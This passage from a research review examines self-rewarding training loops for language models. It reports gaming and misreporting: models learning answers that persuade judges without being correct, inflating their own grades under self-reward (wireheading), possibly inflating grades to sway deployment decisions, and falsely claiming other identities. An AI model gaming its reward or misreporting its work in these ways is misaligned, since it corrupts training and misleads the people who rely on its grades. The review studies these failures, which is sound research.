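He and colleagues tested self-checking without such help on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 5 and 9 can reach 35 with (9 − 2) × 5. Finding the expression takes some search, but a short calculation is enough to check it.

Two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were trained on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution and was then prompted to judge whether it was correct, and that verdict became the reward. Both models were more accurate on separate puzzles when trained this way than when rewarded for low entropy.

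Around update 200, the judge's verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50% for the rest of training. The true success rate rose throughout. But 50% is low for yes-or-no verdicts, so the judge was far from reliable even in the run that worked.

The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from above 60% to over 80%. A simple program can check Countdown answers, which makes the judge's errors easy to measure but also means that nobody needs a language model to judge them. The experiment shows that self-checking can work when the answer contains everything needed to check it.

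### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theoretical explanation for the success of these loops. They measure how suitable a model is for self-reward by

κ = average over prompts of 1 / π(y*|x)

where y* is the model's single most likely answer to prompt x. If that answer has a probability of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, κ is (2 + 100)/2 = 51. Long answers make κ enormous: with 100 tokens at a probability of 0.9 each, it is about 38,000.

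Their first theorem concerns a single round of training on n samples. In the hardest cases, leaving aside constants and logarithmic terms, the failure rate is at least

√(κ · log|Π| / n)

where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. A model that starts out very unsure therefore needs a very large number of samples. The second result covers repeated rounds. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the influence of the starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds.

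These guarantees assume that the best model for the training objective is among those that training can produce. They also assume that, in every round and for every prompt, the most likely answer keeps at least some fixed probability and remains more likely than any other answer by a fixed margin.

The more serious limitation is the choice of reward. Fu and colleagues use the log-probability of the answer, so the model never reads or grades anything. This is a confidence reward, and "failure" in the first theorem means that the trained model gives its own most probable answer a probability of one half or less, regardless of whether that answer is correct. The theory explains how a model's answers can become consistent from a poor start, which is the sharpening that confidence rewards already produce. It does not establish whether a model's written grades are any good.

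### Answers that convince the judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran a self-judging loop while checking the answers against a hidden key. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and judged its own answers. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou also prevented the model from reasoning at length before answering, so that it would have plenty of opportunity to make mistakes.

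After two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%. Accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%.

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. The amount by which a judge overstates accuracy is

accepted share − accuracy = (share wrong × rate of accepting wrong answers) − (share right × rate of rejecting right answers)

so it can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Here the limit was 79 points, and the judge reached 73.5. When Zhou let the model reason at length on a similar set of problems, it started at 84% accuracy, and the judge overstated this by only 8.6 points. The danger is greatest on problems that a model usually gets wrong, which is also where a substitute for an answer key would be most valuable.

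Zhou's figures also give a rough estimate of the generation–verification gap. Keeping only the accepted answers would have raised accuracy from 21% to about 28% before training, but by only about one percentage point after it. Training had removed nearly all the information that the judge's verdicts carried about which answers were correct, without making the model better at maths.

To test whether the judge was becoming more lenient or the answers more persuasive, Zhou froze the original judge and gave it wrong answers from before and after one round of training. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the change was in the answers. The later wrong answers it accepted were shorter and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

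In a control run, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key and kept everything else the same. The judge's acceptance rate did not diverge from the model's actual accuracy, which rose by only about 3 points. Training this short could not have taught the model much under any reward, so the flat accuracy in the self-judged run is weaker evidence against self-judging than the judge's inflated grades are.

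Other models were no better at spotting the errors. In one of the runs, Zhou gave the same answers to several judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

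After training, all three families accepted wrong answers to 255 problems where they had not all accepted the earlier answer. For 117 of those problems, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer. Using the panel's unanimous acceptance as the reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by the larger Qwen model, which was outside the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. The policy had apparently learned to produce answers that language models in general rate as plausible.

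The effect does not always occur. In five runs with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three and did not rise in the other two. The effect can also occur without training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then choose the one it judged best. Choosing this way instead of taking a single program raised the judge's overstatement from 20 points to 59, but raised the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests only from 27% to 29%.

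### Solving before judging

Zhou prompted the judge to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then kept the answer under review visible but required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two. False acceptances fell to 1.2%.

A simple bound shows what had gone wrong with the first prompt. A judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so

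rate of accepting wrong answers ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

The judge solved 93% of these problems, so if it had worked independently, it should have accepted at most 7% of wrong answers. It accepted 71.9%, which means that the answer it was shown influenced its supposedly separate calculation. In RLER, several models vote on each other's answers by answering the question themselves, which avoids some of this influence.

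Zhou also used an independent judge as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched its own. Over three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy again stayed roughly flat.

A judge that has to solve the problem first gives up the advantage self-judging was meant to exploit, that checking an answer is easier than producing one. It is also only as reliable as its own solutions. On the coding problems, committing to a solution first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 38 points to 23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the overstatement grew from 59 points to 64. The method also needs a short final answer to compare, as in a maths problem, so it can't be used on essays.

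This would explain the contrast with Countdown. Anyone can check that (9 − 2) × 5 equals the target of 35 without knowing how to find that expression. To check the answer to a word problem, the judge has to confirm that the calculation fits the story, which is most of the work of solving the problem. A judge that skips this work can only assess whether the answer looks right.

### A judge that grew harsher

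Answers can change to suit a frozen judge like Zhou's, and a judge that keeps training can also change by itself. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) briefly describe a case from ongoing work in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. They trained a model to decide whether answers met a user's requirements, such as being concise or following a requested format. In one version, the judge inferred the requirements from the conversation, and each round of training used the judge's own earlier verdicts.

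Li and colleagues describe a self-judging model that accepted fewer answers every round until it rejected nearly everything. The answers were the same throughout, so only the model's standards had changed. Each critique looked plausible when read alone. Li and colleagues give no figures, so the speed of the drift is unknown. Zhou's loop produced the opposite error, but making the judge stricter would have made this failure worse.

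This kind of drift would also be hard to notice during training, because falling grades would look like a drop in answer quality. Once every answer in a group scored zero, GRPO would have no differences in score to learn from.

Li and colleagues recommend an outside reference that does not change with the model. They cite an Anthropic system for long tasks in which one agent does the work and a fixed evaluator judges it. This system did much better than a single model doing both. Keeping the judge fixed prevents drift, but the policy can still learn to fool it. When Zhou trained the Qwen model against a separate Llama judge, the judge ended up overstating accuracy by about 40 points.

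### Favouring one's own work

A model that judges its own answers against someone else's may also be biased towards its own. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may actually be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate bias from justified preference. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions and had two other models score them on a ten-point scale. They treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points of each other. They then measured bias as how often a judge picked its own answer from such a pair, minus a baseline from pairs that contained none of its answers.

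More capable judges were often no less biased. Several leading models could reliably tell a good answer from a much worse one but still favoured their own answers when the two were equally good. Asking judges to compare answers on separate qualities, rather than give one overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

Some of the pairs the method labeled "equal" probably were not, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they graded the same answer, about twice the margin that defines a tie. Three human experts grouped answers by quality and agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, also warn that measurements of self-preference are hard to disentangle.

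Hiding who wrote an answer only partly reduces a model's preference for its own answers. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but it came back when they removed differences in style more thoroughly. They suggest that models can recognise and prefer their own work on several levels of meaning, so changing the surface of the text is not enough.

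In a self-rewarding loop, a model scores only its own answers. If it adds half a point to each, the extra cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average or DPO compares two answers. The bias does more damage when the model's answers compete with better ones from elsewhere. Even leading models can fall short of skilled people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a model that favours its own work chose training examples from a mixture of that work and human work, it would tend to discard the examples that could teach it most.

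A judge's grades can also depend on its character, meaning the values and dispositions developers train into it. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that models trained to have different characters gave different scores to the same stories. The judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family. For a model that grades itself during training, the difference in scores may matter more than the favouritism, because an update that alters its character could change the grade it gives to the same answer.

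## Where could new knowledge come from if the model supplies its own reward?

Song and colleagues found that a model gains almost nothing from grading its own answers about facts it never learned. More generally, if a model generates its own training data and reward, and nothing else enters the loop, training cannot give it more information about the world. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. The theorem applies to games too, but information in this sense is narrower than what we usually call knowledge, so the theorem is consistent with the success of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself.

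### Copying a copy

The theorem is about mutual information, the quantity behind empowerment. The mutual information I(X; Y) is how much seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose X is the result of a fair coin toss, and a model has a record of it that is 90% likely to be right. The toss had 1 bit of uncertainty and 0.47 bits remain, so the record carries 0.53 bits of information. If the first model sends its record to a second model, and 10% of transmissions are wrong, the second model is 82% likely to have the right result and holds only 0.32 bits. If the first model sends the record a thousand times, the second can work out exactly what the record is and holds 0.53 bits. It can never get more, because repeating the record can't correct a mistake in it.

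Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this to language models that train on their own questions and answers. They describe one round of training as a chain:

X → P_t → (P_t, Q_t) → P_{t+1}

Here X is the capability the model is trying to acquire, P_t stands for the model's parameters in round t, and Q_t is the data it generates. The argument has two steps:

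1. The model produces Q_t from its parameters and some random numbers that have nothing to do with X. The pair (P_t, Q_t) therefore carries no more information about X than P_t alone.
2. Training computes P_{t+1} from that pair. A computation can lose information about X but cannot add any, so I(X; P_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; P_t).

Confidence scores, majority votes and self-judged grades all come from the model's parameters and chance, so they belong in Q_t. A better-designed reward of this kind does not raise the limit.

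An outside signal S does raise it. Li and colleagues, whose self-judging model came to reject nearly everything, give the corresponding bound:

I(X; P_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; P_t) + I(X; S | P_t)

The last term is whatever the signal reveals about X that the model did not already have.

This limit depends on the source of the information, which is not always the source of the reward. An RND learner in *Montezuma's Revenge* generates its own reward, but every screen comes from the game, so it can keep learning about the game. Questions written by someone else can also contain new information, even without answers. When their loop had stalled, Wang and colleagues added outside maths questions and had the model answer them and check its own answers. Its average maths score rose by a further 2.1 points.

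### Decline has other causes too

The inequality allows a model's information to stay the same forever, so it doesn't by itself imply that training will make the model worse. Li and colleagues argue that in practice limited samples and imperfect training do cause information to be lost. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, work out a simple case in which each new model exactly reproduces the frequencies in N samples from the previous one. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, then shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N per round. With 100 samples per round, about 37% of it is left after 100 rounds.

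Performance can also decline in loops that use outside signals. In the main demonstration by Wang and colleagues, accuracy on maths problems peaked at 43% in round 4 and fell to 29% by round 15. This loop checked the model's answers against the correct ones, so the inequality doesn't explain the fall. The model had come to rely on fewer ways of solving problems, and the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75% to 56%.

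### Finding the factors of 8,051

The prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. For anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic, the number itself determines them, so in the sense used by the theorem there is no uncertainty to remove:

H(factors | 8,051) = 0

Finding the factors of 8,051 still takes work. Trying each prime in turn succeeds on the 23rd, but it is faster to notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Either way, multiplying 83 by 97 confirms the answer without asking anyone. A model that found the factors and trained on them could then answer immediately. This would be useful, even though the model's mutual information with the answer would not have changed.

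The inequality therefore limits how much information a model has, but not how much of it a limited reasoner can use. Zenil and colleagues warn against confusing the two and give an example that amounts to a search through boxes. One of n closed boxes contains a prize, and a learner has time to open b of them. On average it learns

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

bits about where the prize is. With 16 boxes, opening none gives 0 bits, opening eight gives 2.5 and opening 15 gives all 4. The contents of the boxes determined the answer all along, and extra work only made more of that information available.

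Zenil and colleagues conclude that the inequality cannot show which learning method is better, because it applies to both a theorem prover and a program that only imitates text. They also promote their own symbolic method, but this conclusion doesn't depend on it.

The limit matters more in some subjects than in others. A model that has learned the axioms of arithmetic already has, in the theorem's sense, every result that follows from them, though deriving those results could take any amount of computation. But if it has no evidence about who won yesterday's election, it can't work out the winner by thinking longer.

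### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, replace the standard measure of information with one that takes the observer's computing power into account. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to some data within a time limit T, and choose the one with the smallest total of

length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data using it

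The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that this observer can learn. The number of extra bits needed to encode the data using that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer. If the best program is 2,000 bits long and encoding the data with it takes another 30,000, the epiplexity is 2,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 30,000.

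Computation can increase either quantity. A secure random-number generator might expand a 100-bit seed into a million bits. The output contains at most 100 bits of information by the standard measure, but an observer without the time to work out the seed sees nearly a million bits of noise, with almost nothing to learn.

In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Some groups of cells hold together, move across the grid and interact in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited time could simulate every cell, but one with less time predicts better by learning how these groups behave. That observer's best program therefore contains more structure than the rules that generated the data.

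The standard inequality does not account for this because it treats a calculation and its reverse as equally easy. Multiplying 83 by 97 is much easier than factoring 8,051, and the difference in difficulty grows quickly for larger numbers.

This explains how a model could learn something new to it from data that it computed itself. What it learns may not be useful, though. Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn, not whether that structure helps with any particular task, so a model could spend its whole training learning the behaviour of patterns that are of no use to anyone.

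### Who won the game?

Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero as one of their puzzles. It learned from the rules and a learning algorithm, without human games, and the resulting large network plays better than any person. Yet by the standard measures it seems to have learned almost nothing, because the rules and the algorithm are both short to describe.

The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, much as 8,051 determines its factors, so self-play is a way to compute consequences of the rules. It works because the rules also determine who wins, so a policy that wrongly rates a position as winning can lose the game and the reward. Zenil and colleagues therefore don't regard self-play as a closed loop, even though the learner generates all the games. They say the same of a system that writes its own proofs and has a proof checker test them, or one that rewrites programs and measures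 how fast they run.

Li and colleagues likewise count proof checkers and software tests as outside signals, and attribute their value to the information they add. But a proof checker only applies fixed rules. If a model already knows those rules and has the proof, the checker's verdict adds no information in the theorem's sense. The checker instead does a calculation that the model might have done badly or not at all. Zhou's self-judging model, for instance, accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve, while a proof checker's verdict does not depend on how neatly the proof is laid out.

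A laboratory measurement, by contrast, can reveal something that no calculation from the model's existing knowledge would have produced. Such information can be enough to correct the model even if it makes up a shrinking share of training. Zenil and colleagues analyse a model trained with some outside data each round. If the outside share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the model's original error eventually disappears. If the share falls faster, to 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16, half of the error never goes away. The error disappears only if the sum of these shares grows without limit.

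### Inventing problems for a computer to check

AlphaZero needed only one set of rules. A language model that is meant to reason more generally needs a supply of problems, and people have usually written them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model invent its own programming problems and used Python to check them:

1. The model proposes a short program and an input for it.
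2. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects it if it fails, uses forbidden packages or gives different results.
3. The model tries to solve a puzzle with one part missing. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. Python checks the solution, and a correct one earns a reward of 1.

The model also earns a reward for proposing problems. The reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of its attempts at the problem that succeed, except that a problem it never solves earns nothing. A problem solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875 and one solved in four of eight earns 0.5, so the rule favours problems that the model can only just solve. Python supplies the correct result regardless of the model's answers, so a low success rate means that the problem is hard, not that it has no answer.

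The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points on average across six maths benchmarks, though they had trained only on programming. The better one averaged 50.4 across maths and programming, compared with 48.6 for the best earlier model of this size, which had trained on 57,000 problems curated by people.

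The "Zero" in Absolute Zero refers only to the training problems, as the models had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. Some of the improvement in maths may be specific to Qwen, a model family in which even random rewards have produced large gains. A Llama model improved by only 3.4 points in maths. When Wang and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for 15 rounds on another Qwen model, its accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell, so checking every answer with Python did not prevent a decline.

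### Questions that split the vote

Python cannot check most questions written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with a vote. Two copies of a model train in turn, one as a challenger that writes maths questions and the other as a solver. The solver answers each question ten times, and the challenger earns

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

where p is the share of answers that match the most common one. A question on which five of the ten agree earns 1, seven earns 0.6 and ten earns nothing. The system subtracts a penalty for questions that share much of their wording with others in the batch. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven answers agreed, with the most common answer as the label.

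The reward is meant to favour questions that the solver gets right about half the time, but p measures how often the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. Closed loops can still do well for a while. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with this reward gained 6.5 points on maths benchmarks over three rounds and finished ahead of the same model trained with Absolute Zero, possibly because it practised maths directly while Absolute Zero practised programming.

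The score fell in the fourth round. The labels appeared to be getting less reliable: judged against GPT-4o's answers, 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions were also getting harder, as the challenger's reward encourages, and a vote is least reliable on hard questions.

### Why the questions went bad

A question that leaves out a necessary condition can also split the solver's vote, because the solver may answer it differently every time. The challenger can then earn the full reward for a question with no answer, a problem much like that of the noisy television.

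*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer of R-Zero's questions were valid in later rounds. GPT-5.6-Sol checked 200 questions from each round and found that 76.5% were valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter on agreement to remove badly formed questions. Instead, it favored them, and only 27.6% of the questions that passed it in the fifth round were valid.

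To test whether this harms the solver, the researchers trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The model trained on the repaired set scored 49.9 on maths benchmarks, while the other scored 46.5, barely above its starting score of 46.2. Invalid questions therefore account for part of the decline.

Repetition accounts for more of it. By the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of the training questions. The penalty for repetition compares wording, so the challenger could avoid it by changing names and numbers. The penalty treated the most common type of problem as 22 separate groups. *R-Diverse* (2026) independently describes the same failure, in which training questions look varied but follow recurring patterns.

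The repair, called R-Quest, adds two checks. The solver first learns to reject invalid questions, and the challenger loses reward for a question when more than half of the solver's answers reject it. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each new question with eight others, and the challenger gets no reward for the new question if any of them is essentially the same problem. The table compares the two systems after ten rounds.

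| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid questions | 49% | At least 94.5% |
| Majority answers that were correct, on valid questions | 2% | 55% |
| Average maths score (46.2 before training) | 34.6 | 51.9 |

R-Quest's score collapsed in later rounds without the validity check, but fell less steeply without the repetition check and stayed above its starting level.

R-Quest does rely on an outside model, however. The solver learned to recognise invalid questions from labels written by GPT-5.6-Sol, and every later round included examples with those labels. The validity figures in the table also come from GPT-5.6-Sol's judgements, so they partly measure how well R-Quest learned that model's standards. The maths scores don't have this problem because the benchmarks have known answers.

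Training on the labels alone raised the maths score by only 0.9 points, and most of the later gain came from training on problems the model generated. A small amount of outside guidance seems to have been enough to keep the model from training on nonsensical problems.

### When no rule decides

In all these systems, the problems are supposed to have definite answers. Huang and colleagues say that R-Zero remains difficult to apply to creative writing and dialogue, which have no clear standard of correctness. A check in one area also does not supply standards for another. In Absolute Zero, Python verified the code, but the reward did not depend on whether people would find the model's reasoning acceptable. The Llama model sometimes produced reasoning so worrying that Zhao and colleagues called it an "uh-oh moment" and recommended work on safety.

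The rules of chess determine who won a game, and the rules of arithmetic determine whether 83 × 97 is 8,051, but no such rules determine what people want. A model can learn a lot about people's wishes from human writing, and further computation can make better use of that evidence. For example, a model that has read hundreds of residents' letters about their town library might notice on reflection that many complaints about different things come from people who work late.

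But suppose the model has no more evidence at that point and still gives a 60% chance that residents would choose longer opening hours over a larger children's section, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The model could answer the question a thousand times, take a majority vote and train on the result. This sharpening would make it choose longer hours every time, but the chance that residents agree would still be 60%. To find out what they want, somebody would have to ask them or watch what they choose.

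## What happens when a system chooses its own reward?

Letting a model name its own reward would be much quicker than asking people what they want or checking answers against a key. In the self-judging loops described earlier, the model at least had a question to answer about its work, such as whether a solution was correct. But if training can also change the number the model reports, or if nobody tells the model what the number should measure, the model can earn more reward without learning anything new or writing a better answer.

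### The theory of wireheading

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the word "wireheading" to experiments from 1954 in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of looking for food. They treat wireheading as one kind of reward hacking. In most reward hacking, the learner exploits a poor measure of the goal, as when a policy writes long answers because the reward model scores them highly. A wireheading learner interferes with the measurement itself. A better measure would fix the usual kind of reward hacking, but to prevent wireheading, designers have to keep the learner from tampering with the measurement.

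In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed ideal learners with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets a learner replace its observations with any others it chooses. A learner that maximises reward would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward. One with a fixed goal would show itself the goal achieved, and one rewarded for accurate predictions would make its observations easy to predict. Only a learner that seeks knowledge would leave the box alone, because fake observations would teach it nothing about the world. This favours information gain as a reward, but a learner rewarded only for gaining information would not necessarily do what its designers want.

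Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed a different remedy in 2016. Their learner treats reward as evidence about what is valuable, so a faked reward is merely bad evidence. They also had to restrict the learner's actions, but the restriction depends on the learner's beliefs, so designers do not have to list every form of tampering in advance.

Africa and Ting prove a short lemma about when wireheading pays. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that:

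1. one action, such as claiming full marks, always produces a reward of 1
2. honest work produces at most r on average, where r is less than 1
3. the learner can claim full marks in every situation.

A learner that always claims full marks collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

No policy can beat this, because no single reward exceeds 1. If the learner works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible, it collects at most

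r + γ / (1 − γ)

The first total exceeds the second by 1 − r, which is positive, so claiming full marks is the better choice at every step, whatever the discount factor.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, honest work receives a reward of at most r = 0.6 per step, and full marks are a reward of 1. A system that claims full marks at every step then has a total discounted reward of 10. If it works honestly for one step before claiming full marks, its total is at most 9.6, and if it always works honestly, its total is at most 6.

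The proof is short because the result follows almost immediately from the assumptions. These assumptions fit unusually well when a model's grade of its own answer is its reward, since the model can write "1" after any answer. A terrible summary given full marks gets the same reward as an excellent one given full marks, though the lemma doesn't imply that the answer must be bad.

### Grades that count and grades that don't

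Africa and Ting tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Training came in three versions:

| Version | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
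| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade versions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade counted.

When Llama wrote summaries in the Selfgrade version, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control version, both were about 0.20. Accuracy here is ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, not the share of summaries that were correct. Still, the lower score in Selfgrade suggests that Llama was mostly no longer doing the task.

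This happens because the training method, REINFORCE, compares each reward with a running average of recent rewards and makes an action more likely when its reward beats that average. It treats the answer and the grade as a single action. If the average is 0.7 and the model grades its own poor summary 0.9, the update makes both the poor summary and the high grade more likely. Once nearly every grade is 1, no grade can beat the average by much, and learning almost stops.

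The model graded its own summaries too highly even when the grades didn't count toward its reward. Its grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 in the Honest version, compared with 0.92 in the Selfgrade version. Africa and Ting call the excess in the Honest version baseline overconfidence. Some of it may come from comparing grades and accuracy scores that use different scales, because a good one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference. Despite its name, the Honest version did not reward honest grading, unlike DeepSeekMath-V2's training. The external score strengthened or weakened the grade together with the answer, whatever the grade was.

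On arithmetic and film reviews, the excess in the Honest version was close to zero or negative. The Selfgrade version inflated grades on film reviews by only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suspect that honest work on an ambiguous task has a low expected reward, so a model learns sooner to give itself high grades, which are certain to be rewarded. As in Zhou's experiments, part of the difference must also come from accuracy, because a model that is usually right cannot inflate its grades by much.

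Mistral still got 75% of the sums right in the Selfgrade version while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to cheat without forgetting how to do the task. Each run lasted only 500 rounds and reused 100 examples, and the only way to cheat was to write down a high number. Larger models might not cheat this way, or might do it more subtly. Africa and Ting also warn that separating the grade from the reward may not stop a model that understands its situation from inflating its grades, because it could do so to influence whether developers deploy it.

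### Sixty runs from one model

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, gave even more freedom to Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with 2 billion parameters. Most of the 2,400 training prompts were about the model itself. They covered its feelings and welfare, its personality, the risks of AI and moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong sent a follow-up message asking the model for a reward from 0 to 9 and gave no criteria.

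In half of the 60 runs, the model was asked what reward it would give its response. In the other half, it was told that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself, then asked what reward it wanted.

The number the model chose became the reward for its answer. The reply containing the number earned a reward only for naming a valid one. So, unlike in the Selfgrade version, training did not directly push the model to choose higher numbers, only to write answers that earned them. But the same network writes both the answers and the numbers, so training on the answers could still change how the model chose its rewards.

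GRPO, the training method here, can strongly reinforce a slight preference. Zhong sampled 16 answers to each prompt. Suppose the model gives 14 of them an 8 and the other two a 9. The mean is 8.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each answer with a 9 gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each answer with an 8 gets about −0.38. If both 9s happened to go to flowery answers, the model will write flowery answers more often.

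All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but every one ended up at least somewhat different. Some models claimed to have feelings in a human-like way. Others professed bliss or love for the universe, spoke as a Party loyalist, or wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. One learned to praise its own work with the line "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10." The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but the trained models claimed other identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

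Before training, the model denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering every time it was asked. Many of the trained versions claimed feelings or consciousness, and a few claimed to be suffering. This is very weak evidence that they felt anything, because many trained versions answered yes to almost any question, and the same kind of training also led a Qwen model to falsely call itself Llama-3. Zhong filtered out the versions most prone to answering yes in one comparison. Zhong thinks a model this small is probably not a moral patient (a being whose welfare matters for its own sake), but adds that nobody understands the question well.

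Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. The model also rated its own answers highly before training. When asked to grade 248 of them, it gave a single number only 71 times, and 42 of those were 9s.

### Inflation and drift

The two experiments went wrong in different ways. Inflation means that the model's grades rise without any improvement in its answers. Drift means that the model comes to favour different answers from before. A made-up example with two answers shows why the difference matters for training:

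| | Grade for a plain answer | Grade for a poetic answer |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 5 |
| After inflation | 9 | 8 |
| After drift | 6 | 8 |

Under GRPO, the inflation in this example has no effect on training because the extra three points cancel, but the drift reverses which answer training favours. Inflation causes problems later, when every answer reaches the top of the scale and there are no differences between grades to learn from, or when a person reads the grades and believes them.

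Measuring inflation requires an outside standard, such as the reference summaries that Africa and Ting used. Some answers to a question like "What are you?" are false, but there is no agreed scale of quality to compare their grades with. Drift is easier to detect, because researchers can have each new version of the model grade the same saved answers.

Such a test would help to explain Zhong's results. The models' standards may have changed during training, in a different direction in each run. Or the original model may have rated many styles about equally, so that chance determined which one came to dominate. The self-praising run looks more like inflation, since announcing full marks in the answer is a good way to get a high score from any grader, including the same model.

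A model's persona can vary even when its reward comes from outside. In *what am i if not an ai*, an outside AI judge scored answers for references to being an AI, for engagement and for a coherent identity, with 60% of the weight on the first. This reward discouraged the models from presenting themselves as AIs but didn't specify who they should be instead. Llama became a different person in each run, though always an outdoorsy, working-class American. Mistral became much the same person every time, a Catholic who was usually an American immigrant or the child of immigrants. Chance and the model's existing habits will determine whatever a reward leaves open, which is almost everything when a model sets its own reward without any criteria.

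### Is reward what a trained model wants?

Nothing in these experiments requires a model to want a high reward, or even to know that rewards exist. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a general argument of this kind in 2022, under the slogan that reward is not the optimisation target. Many people had assumed that a reinforcement learner must end up pursuing reward, since reward is what training maximises. Turner objected that this confuses what the training process does with what the trained network tries to do. A basic policy update is

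change in weights = step size × advantage × gradient of log π(action)

Reward enters this formula only through the advantage, which sets the size and direction of the update. The policy does not need to observe its reward. If an action did well, the update strengthens whatever computation led to it, even though that computation might have had nothing to do with reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in which a game-playing learner earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. It had acquired a habit that had always worked, not the designers' goal or a desire for reward.

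Turner's argument also limits what follows from the wireheading lemma. The lemma identifies the best policy for a given reward, but training still has to find that policy. If a learner never tries to claim full marks, reward can't reinforce doing so. The Selfgrade version made this strategy easy to discover because the model had to write a grade after every answer.

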